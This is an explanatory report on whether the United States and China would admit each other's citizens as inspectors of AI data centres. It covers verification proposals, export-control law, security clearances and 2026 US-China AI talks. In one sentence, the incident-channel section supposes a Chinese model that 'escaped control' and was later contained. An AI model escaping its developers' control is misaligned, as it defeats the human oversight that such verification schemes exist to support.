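# Whether the United States and China would accept each other's nationals as AI inspectors

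## What an AI inspector would need to see, and why nationality matters

An AI inspector would visit another country's data centres to check that it is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence. The job does not exist yet, but researchers have proposed it, mainly for the United States and China, because companies in those two countries do most of the world's frontier AI development and neither government is likely to restrain its own companies based only on the other's promise. It is unclear whether either country would accept inspectors who are citizens of the other, since as of late November 2026 the two have no known agreement that provides for AI inspections of any kind. The available evidence comes from the two countries' laws, their treatment of foreign inspectors in other fields, and their stated positions.

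Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. These chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. (The paper is a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people.) A leading developer needs thousands of such chips, wired together into an AI cluster to work on one task. A cluster may fill one data centre or stretch over several. During training, it adjusts the model's weights, a set of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until the model performs well. The final weights are the finished model,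 so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the chips or the research.

### Three levels of access

What an inspector must see depends on what the agreement restricts. To check a limit on chips, an inspector must count them. To check a limit on the size of training runs, the inspector needs records of what the chips did. To check a rule about how a company may build a model, or about what the model may be able to do, the inspector must examine the model itself.

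Site access covers the building, the number of chips and the cabling between them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors might compare the identifier on each chip with a declared inventory, confirm that the site holds only approved types of chip, and look for signs of tampering. The cabling shows how many chips can work together as one cluster. A visitor would get a good idea of how much computing power the site has. That is useful to a rival, though much of it may already be known, since satellites can reveal the rough scale of a data centre.

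How sensitive the rest of this information is depends on who owns the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider lists of chips and sites much less sensitive than accounts of what the chips are doing. They accept that an enemy could use such a list to pick military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Generals, however, will not want a rival to know where all the chips are if they come to think of them as a crucial part of their strength.

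An inspector can learn little from site access, because AI chips are general-purpose and a room full of them looks much the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a prohibited one.

Records access is meant to close that gap. It covers logs of what the chips have done, transcripts of training runs and measurements such as electricity use. An inspector could use these to judge whether the owner used the chips as declared. But a competitor could also learn from them when a company trained its models, for how long and on how many chips, and so get a fairly good idea of its plans.

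The level of detail in power records matters a great deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, notes that a single chip's power draw, sampled a thousand times a second, can under some conditions reveal the data the chip is processing. Aggregated power figures don't carry that risk, but they still help an outsider estimate how much computing took place.

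Access to model internals covers the weights, the training code, the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors at an AI company reviewing code, checking that the company has carried out its safety tests properly, and interviewing key staff. Checking records can also require access to internals. A log can be false, and one way to test it is to rerun part of the training and see whether the result matches, which requires the code, the data and the weights. For this reason, the declarations of use in Baker and colleagues' scheme contain all three. Baker and colleagues want special hardware to check them so that no outsider reads the contents.

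### What a visitor could carry away

Harack and colleagues argue most directly that human inspectors are tolerable. They say a person who enters a data centre with only human senses is exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and the connections between machines, which are what the inspection is meant to examine. They add that inspectors have already worked in more sensitive places, most notably under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the best-known case of rivals admitting each other's nationals.

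For site access this seems right, since an inspector can't read a model's weights by looking at a server cabinet. The argument does depend on the host keeping military equipment and other secrets out of the building, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The number of chips also helps, because it limits how often inspectors can visit and so how often they could misuse their access. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, too many to inspect in detail repeatedly, so Harack and colleagues expect one full check of each site, followed by occasional visits after repairs, on a challenge from the other side, or at random. Scher and colleagues want more than this at the start, with inspectors having continuing physical access to chips until better technology can take over some of the work.

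But limiting inspectors to "only human senses" stops helping once the inspector is an expert with training code on the screen. Such a person could not memorise a model's weights but could remember an idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in methods. An engineer who grasped something comparable from a few pages of code could take it home without stealing a file. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility, but a search at the door cannot stop them from leaving with what they remember.

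Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be provably wiped. They sketch a closed facility for "assessors", the people who examine code, data or models. Assessors would see only what the host has agreed to show and could send out only a single bit per judgement, in effect "complies" or "does not comply". Afterwards they might accept a years-long ban on working for any state or major AI company. At the extreme, they might live for years in a place cut off from outside networks, though Harack and colleagues think this unworkable in most cases. Even the work ban fits poorly with the usual idea of a government inspector, who expects to return to a government job.

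They also doubt that a human reader would add much when the object is a huge data set or a finished model rather than a shorter document, such as a plan for how a model will run. That is a reason to keep people away from the largest secrets. It is a weaker reason to keep them away from code, which people can read and which technology companies already show to foreign governments under tight control. Microsoft and Huawei, for example, let officials examine source code in secured rooms.

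Planted devices are a separate danger. The human-senses argument holds only if the inspector leaves nothing behind, and a data centre has many places to hide a device. Harack and colleagues advise planners to assume that any hardware close to computing or networking equipment could serve in an attack, through channels that include power use, electromagnetic signals, heat and sound. A small sensor near the right rack might therefore collect information that an inspector could not see. A host can search visitors, escort them and insist on supplying the tools, but then the inspecting state has to consider whether the tools are accurate. Some schemes make the problem worse by requiring new equipment to stay on the site permanently. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the traffic between chips or measure their power use, and they want both sides to vet the interception devices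 thoroughly before anyone attaches them.

### The tradeoff and managed access

All of these worries are examples of what arms control scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which revealing the information that proves a country is complying may also make it less secure. Harack and colleagues say the severity of the tradeoff depends particularly on how sensitive the information is, whether the method of checking reveals more than the agreement needs, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know. If the other side's spies have already seen everything an inspector might see by accident, admitting the inspector does not make the host less secure.

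By that standard, the levels of access differ greatly. Site access exposes moderately sensitive facts, some of which are visible from space. Model internals are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival cannot count on getting them any other way. The closest cautionary precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. One of the main reasons is that effective checks would have required collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including its trade secrets. AI poses a similar problem because the most sensitive material often belongs to private firms that compete with firms in the inspecting country.

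The usual remedy in arms control is managed access, which lets inspectors check what they came for while the host shrouds, logs off or removes unrelated secrets. Nuclear inspectors have accepted covers over equipment, and have weighed and measured objects from the outside instead of looking at them directly. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would have officials read training data under supervision, with a log of who saw what and protection against copying. Nobody has yet worked out such measures for AI in the detail that a treaty would need, and Harack and colleagues expect that work to take place before and during any negotiation.

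Managed access works best when a host can hide its secrets without hiding the evidence inspectors need. For example, it can cover a screen and still let a visitor count the racks. But when inspectors need to check whether training code uses a forbidden method, the code is both the secret and the evidence, so they can't do the check if the host hides it. This is the main reason so many researchers turn to a data centre on neutral ground or to confidential computing, which means running a program inside protected hardware so that nobody can read the data.

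### Why the passport matters

The risks above apply to inspectors of any nationality. A Swiss engineer, for example, could not forget training code after seeing it. Nationality affects where the knowledge is likely to go and whether the inspector may lawfully see it at all.

In practice, the first obstacle is legal. American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so an inspector's citizenship can determine what a company may show. Loyalty is the more obvious worry, since a host will assume that a rival's citizen wants the rival to win, and may be right. Even an inspector with no wish to spy is exposed to pressure, because his or her career, family and legal status are in a country whose government may want to know what the inspector saw. Interviews add to the risk because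 they give a foreign official a legitimate reason to meet the host's best engineers, whom an intelligence service might like to recruit.

Credibility, however, favors using the inspecting state's own nationals. That state has to believe the inspectors' report, and Scher and colleagues expect deep suspicion, with Beijing and Washington each assuming that the other is hiding chips. A government that suspicious will trust its own people before anyone else's, but their nationality will also make the host nervous. This conflict is mild when inspectors count chips and severe when they read code.

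### Who would inspect under the published proposals

The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to an answer. It would give the United States and China the first two seats on a governing council. Each would run its own verification effort in parallel, coordinated by a technical body. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin only with written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" who are physically present at the training facility. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, and they would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

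Taken at face value, this puts a representative of the Chinese government inside an American training facility, able to see the code and stop the run. The approved list limits what the inspector could learn from the code, because code that uses only listed techniques should contain few ideas that the other side does not know. The list does not protect the training data, which the host must also open to the technical body's staff. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and they wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

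The wording leaves some room for foreign nationals, because a person can represent a government without being its citizen, and the article on training sets no nationality rule for the inspectors or the technical body's staff. The natural reading is still that each government would send its own citizens, since parallel efforts are meant to let each country satisfy itself.

Other proposals are less specific about who would inspect. Wasil and colleagues (2024) refer to "national or international inspectors" and leave the design of an inspection agency to later research. Baker and colleagues allow the checking party to be a government body or a third party, and deliberately do not address which organisations should do the work. They note that nuclear arms control has used both kinds, with the International Atomic Energy Agency checking agreements among many countries and American and Soviet institutions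 checking agreements between the two.

Harack and colleagues likewise take no position. They mention several options, including a system in which states send groups of experts to examine one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, already do. But they expect the inspecting state to prefer direct inspection, because the information is more reliable, and the inspected state to prefer an intermediary that can protect its secrets. Under an agreement that bound both countries, the United States and China would each inspect and be inspected, so each would have reason to want its own people in the other's data centres but an intermediary's people in its own.

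## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They have announced no arrangement for checking each other's conduct, by inspectors or any other means. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and each meeting added a little to the one before.

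### The three summits

The two governments had held talks on AI once before, on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, that meeting ended without a joint statement, a shared project or new rules. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in resuming the talks and dealt with China mainly over chips.

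Trump's state visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 revived the talks. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, meaning limits on how AI is built or used, but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments could pursue that aim without inspecting each other,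 because the threat comes from third parties.

The first session of the new dialogue took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue begins"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Economic officials now run the talks on both sides, whereas in 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the Americans and the foreign ministry led for the Chinese. The change may help the talks survive, because both governments want the trade truce to last, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over chips. It also means that the talks are not led by the diplomats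 and soldiers who usually negotiate inspections.

Both governments announced the incident channel on 26 September, at the end of the Washington summit (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese version, as summarised in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), has the same three parts: a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a next session in November. The main visible difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese version keeps the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Neither side's reported commitments cover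 inspection, access to sites or verification.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing's official summary called for closer coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent gave the American account to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

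The agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is the closest the two countries came in 2026 to a rule about conduct, and it has no means of enforcement. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which actions count as major. The rule would also be exceptionally hard to inspect, because an inspector confirming that an officer and not a program had approved a strike would need to see inside a military command system, which either country would guard more closely than a commercial data centre.

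Little had changed by early December. UDN reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but there is no known public confirmation that it met or account of what happened there. On 3 December, the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami, was still days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the business for Miami. Trump and Xi had also issued a joint statement with Russian President Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times lists reducing nuclear risks among its topics, but not AI.

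### The incident channel and shared testing methods

There is no public sign that the incident channel was working by late November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that American officials announced plans for the channel before the leaders met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, but after Shenzhen, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

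The two countries' military talks are much further along than their AI dialogue. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month. Officers there reviewed how both sides had followed their agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft during the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That review is a modest form of checking that doesn't require anyone to board the other side's ships, and neither government has announced an equivalent for the AI dialogue.

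Even a working channel would serve a different purpose from inspection. The government that sends an alert decides what to reveal and when, while an inspector looks for what the host has not volunteered. A channel could still create some demand for inspection. If Beijing reported that one of its models had escaped control and was now contained, Washington would want to verify the containment and could not do so over a phone line.

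In his 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods would not oblige either country to share its test results, and it would not let one country's experts test the other's models.

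An exchange of methods could still be useful groundwork for inspections. Inspectors need to agree on a test and on what counts as failing it, and two governments that measure danger differently would argue over the results. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries imposed similar duties on their own companies, each would have something specific to ask the other about. Neither government has said publicly that it will negotiate such duties.

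### What each government wants

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. His remarks after the summit were softer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026) reports that Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference.

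These remarks are compatible if Trump mainly objects to rules made by international bodies, and less to a bargain he strikes with Xi himself. They could also just be meant for different audiences. Either way, his administration wants to keep the US lead in AI. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and he called Chinese models dangerous.

China says it wants international rules, preferably made through the United Nations. When a reporter asked Guo in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said China supports the UN as the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China took a similar position in a joint statement with the Netherlands on 25 November,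 which supports multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*.

Support for governance through the UN is not the same as support for inspection, and no Chinese official is known to have offered foreigners access to Chinese data centres. Some influential Chinese voices are wary of restrictions altogether. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not adopt limits that hold back development merely because of fears. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. (His remarks come third-hand, through SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that draws on SCMP.)

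A UN body would probably recruit inspectors from many countries, which would make it easier to keep Americans out of Chinese sites and Chinese citizens out of American ones. Washington seems readier to accept a bilateral deal, since Trump dislikes "globalist" regulation. But with no international agency to supply staff, each government would be more likely to send its own people, making nationality a bigger problem.

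Experts in both countries hope for much less than inspection. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get used to talking before the first AI crisis. China's Fudan University (2026) published a more optimistic view after the May summit, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expects faster progress on farm trade than on AI or chips, and thinks easy deals could build trust for harder ones. On military AI, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to write precise limits, let alone verify that each side is following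 them.

The two countries are constantly at odds over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, had already backed the AI dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports.

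An espionage allegation added to the strain. In November Jensen Huang abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports linked him to an alleged Chinese spy, and he has since returned to the post. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. In Washington, the reports gave momentum to calls for tougher measures against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. An American politician would therefore have trouble defending a plan to let Chinese officials into AI companies, whether or not the allegation is true.

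### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some American AI companies have agreed to admit evaluators from outside organisations. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", which endorsed the proposal but did not commit xAI to admitting evaluators.

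China relies on the state for this kind of oversight. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms when officials inspect it. The measures don't give independent evaluators a permanent role inside the company, and regulators have less need of them because they can demand answers themselves.

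Embedded evaluators could make foreign inspectors somewhat more practical. A company that hosts evaluators has to decide which records outsiders may see, where they may read them and what they may report. A treaty providing for managed access would have to settle the same questions. Companies might also find that they can tolerate scrutiny they once feared.

But the practice does little to address concerns about inspectors' nationality. An American company can choose evaluators it trusts, bind them by contract and sue them at home if they leak, but it could do none of this with a Chinese official. Having American evaluators might even weaken the case for foreign ones, because Washington could argue that its companies were already under independent scrutiny. Beijing would have little reason to trust Americans working inside American companies, and it could not offer Washington an equivalent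 because Chinese companies have no similar evaluators.

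## A Chinese inspector at an American AI cluster: United States law

No general American law bars a Chinese citizen from entering a commercial data centre. Export rules limit what the visitor may learn there, but for a purely commercial cluster they are less restrictive than many people assume. The bigger obstacles for a Chinese inspector would be the secrecy rules that cover defence work, the recent bans on Chinese nationals at sensitive American sites, and the company itself, which can usually refuse a visitor for any reason.

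### When a visit counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls the export of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. Its deemed-export rule, set out in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item, rather than the item itself. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it. The rule does not cover object code, the form that a computer runs, so an inspector could generally try out a finished program without causing a deemed export.

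BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways that controlled technology or source code can be released to a foreign person. Either the person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology or code, or someone passes it on in speech or writing. Looking at a closed server is not a release, because it doesn't give the visitor a better idea of how to build one. An engineer who explains the server's design has released technology, even if the visitor never saw the server. Giving someone a password that opens controlled code needs the same permission as exporting the code.

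Site visits can therefore be risky even when looking at the equipment is harmless. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists site visits, demonstrations and oral briefings among the occasions for a deemed export. At an AI cluster, the most likely accident is that an escort reveals controlled technical information while answering an inspector's questions.

The export's destination is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to a Chinese citizen who lives in Beijing is an export to China. A Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. (BIS's explanatory page *Deemed Exports* uses the looser phrase "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation is binding.) The rule does not cover American permanent residents, refugees or others with protected status. An inspector from Hong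 Kong would count as Chinese, because American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026).

A deemed export to China needs a licence only if sending the same information to China would need one. In that case, the company must get the licence before releasing the information. Much ordinary commercial technology needs no licence, and BIS's rules don't cover publicly available technology and software.

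### Racks, logs and training code

Suppose that a Chinese citizen who lives in Beijing inspects a private training cluster that does no government work.

A Chinese inspector could count the racks without a licence. The number of machines in a room is not "technology" as the regulation defines it, and seeing the outside of a server does not reveal how to make it. An older University of Pittsburgh guide, *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, advises that a foreign person may even operate controlled equipment in the United States without a licence, as long as nobody releases the technology or source code behind it. The company would still have to keep design drawings and maintenance manuals out of the inspector's sight.

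Usage logs would normally need no licence either. A record showing that 8,000 chips ran for nine days, and how much electricity they drew, is commercially sensitive, but nobody could learn from it how to build a chip or write a program. Some logs, though, contain the settings of a training run, or fragments of source code that the software printed when it failed. A company would need to read the logs before the inspector did and remove any such material, or check whether it could lawfully show it.

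Training source code is different because reading it is plainly a release, and so a deemed export to China. But the inspector needs a licence only if the code falls into a controlled category, and no known category specifically covers AI training code. The short-lived control on model weights that BIS introduced in January 2025 did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Older controls, such as those on encryption, could still cover parts of the code. BIS also restricts some items outside the controlled categories when the exporter knows that they will serve certain military purposes, and it requires licences for many more items when they go to organisations on its restricted lists. An inspector on loan from a Chinese military laboratory might therefore need a licence where another Chinese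 national would not.

A company might need an export licence to show a Chinese official its training code. A wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, so any sensible company would first ask BIS for a ruling or a licence, whether or not it needed one.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it also controls the related software and technology. But as of June 2026, the government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, exempted deemed exports from the licence requirements for advanced chips. Those requirements would therefore not apply if the inspector learned something controlled about how an AI chip works. BIS amended the section in November 2026, but the exemption probably still stands, because National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes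 the amendments and mentions no change to it.

The exemption spares American chip companies from seeking a licence for every Chinese engineer they employ. BIS has been stricter with some newer technologies, withholding the general exemption from Chinese citizens for quantum computing items and the most advanced methods of making transistors. It makes allowances for people who already had jobs in the field in September 2024, but these would not cover a visiting inspector. An inspector is unlikely to learn how to make transistors at a data centre, however, so the stricter rules would matter more at a chip factory.

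### Model weights since November 2026

From January 2025 until November 2026, the regulations contained an explicit control on model weights. It came from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days to manage the global spread of advanced chips and models. The rule covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the test. These weights needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would review applications for China with a presumption of denial.

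That rule would have applied to a Chinese inspector. It exempted deemed exports only to permanent regular employees of companies based in a short list of favoured countries, and an inspector would not work for one of those companies.

The Trump administration never enforced the control. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements. National Law Review reports that the control remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when an interim rule took effect that removed it and the diffusion rule's ranking of countries.

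American export law therefore has no specific control on the weights of a frontier model. Few companies would choose to let a Chinese inspector examine them, but one that did would only have to check whether an older, more general category applied. The change does not show that Washington has relaxed about Chinese access to AI, because the same November rule tightened controls on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could bring back a control on weights at any time.

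### Clearances and defence work

The rules for classified information are much stricter. Under Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, only American citizens are normally eligible for a security clearance. Even people with a clearance may see only the classified information they need for their work.

The order makes a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency with a compelling reason may give such a person limited access for a specific project. The agency may share only information that the United States has decided it could release to the person's country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Under the rules for defence contractors, this limited access never includes top secret material. A Chinese citizen could get almost no access under these conditions, because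 the United States would first have to decide that it could share the information with China, and American investigators would then have to check ten years of a life spent mostly in China.

Treaty inspectors don't usually need clearances. The Soviet inspectors who visited American missile sites under the 1987 treaty had none, and escorts took them to what the treaty entitled them to see. A president can also decide to share some classified information with a foreign government. The clearance rules matter for AI inspectors mainly because they stop a host from treating a Chinese inspector like any other outside specialist, who could get a clearance and then walk around freely.

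American AI companies are doing more defence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If some of that work runs on a cluster that a treaty covers, the host has to keep the inspector away from it. Military technical data also falls under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Boston College explains that under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. The Chinese-born Canadian who counted as Canadian at a commercial cluster would therefore also count as Chinese where military data was involved. China is under an American arms embargo, so a licence would be very hard to get.

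A company can reduce the problem by putting its defence work in a separate building, as large cloud providers already do for government customers. But a treaty that exempted those buildings would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, since their chips are much the same as those in the company's other buildings. The treaty could instead cover those buildings and let the company remove secrets before each visit by stopping the military jobs and wiping the machines. That would take time, which a host could also use to hide a violation. The United States would have to accept from China whichever arrangement it chose for itself.

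### Bans on Chinese nationals at sensitive sites

Recent American policy has moved towards keeping Chinese nationals out of sensitive places altogether, with or without an escort.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 8,000 citizens of China and Russia had access to the sites, information or technology of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories in fiscal year 2023. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), starting in April 2025. The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual. The law left access to the other laboratories, several of which run supercomputers, to the department's review.

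NASA has worked under a similar restriction since 2011. The Wolf Amendment, a condition that Congress attaches to the agency's budget, prevents it from spending money on direct cooperation with China unless it first certifies that the activity poses no security risk. The condition also covers hosting official Chinese visitors, which would include a government inspector. In September 2025 NASA went further on its own authority and cut off Chinese nationals with valid American visas from its buildings and networks. Some of them had been working on NASA projects as contractors or students.

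The closest case to escorted inspection is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified military data. The news organisation ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that the practice had gone on for years. The engineers had no direct access to the systems, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many of the escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some told ProPublica that they could not judge whether a command was harmless.

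Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and later demanded an outside audit, and Congress banned the practice by law in December. All three acted because theft or sabotage was possible, although no case was publicly known.

The episode is stronger evidence against weak escorts than against escorted inspection. Escorts are useful only if they understand what the visitor is doing, and Microsoft's often did not. The engineers were also changing live military systems, whereas an inspector would look at a commercial system without typing anything. A treaty could require escorts who know the cluster as well as the inspector does. Such escorts could stop an inspector from plugging in a device or opening the wrong file, but not from remembering what was on the screen.

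Politically, the comparison is less encouraging. The Pentagon arrangement was legal and officials had accepted it for years, but it ended within a week of becoming public. An inspection agreement would have the advantage of giving Americans access to Chinese sites in return. Its supporters would still have to explain why Chinese officials should be allowed into a leading AI company's data centre when Chinese engineers are not allowed to help run the Pentagon's email, even under supervision.

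### Chinese researchers already on the staff

American AI companies and universities depend heavily on people from China. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. In 2025 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one.

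These figures count people by where they come from, and some will since have become American citizens or permanent residents. There is no reliable public count of Chinese citizens working on AI in the United States, let alone those with access to model weights. But those who see training code every day surely far outnumber the inspectors any treaty would send.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) warned that China uses both rewards and coercion to obtain AI researchers' expertise. But he also urged the United States to admit foreign students and make foreigners feel welcome, because keeping talented people in the country denies them to its rivals.

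A Chinese inspector would be more dangerous than a Chinese employee. An employee from China has usually chosen to build a life in the United States, and has a job to lose. The employer can vet new staff, limit what each one sees and watch for unusual downloads. If an employee steals, the government can prosecute. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked as an engineer at Google, with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. An inspector would arrive with instructions from Beijing and go home afterwards. Treaties often give inspectors immunity from prosecution. If an inspector with immunity stole, the host could do little more than expel them.

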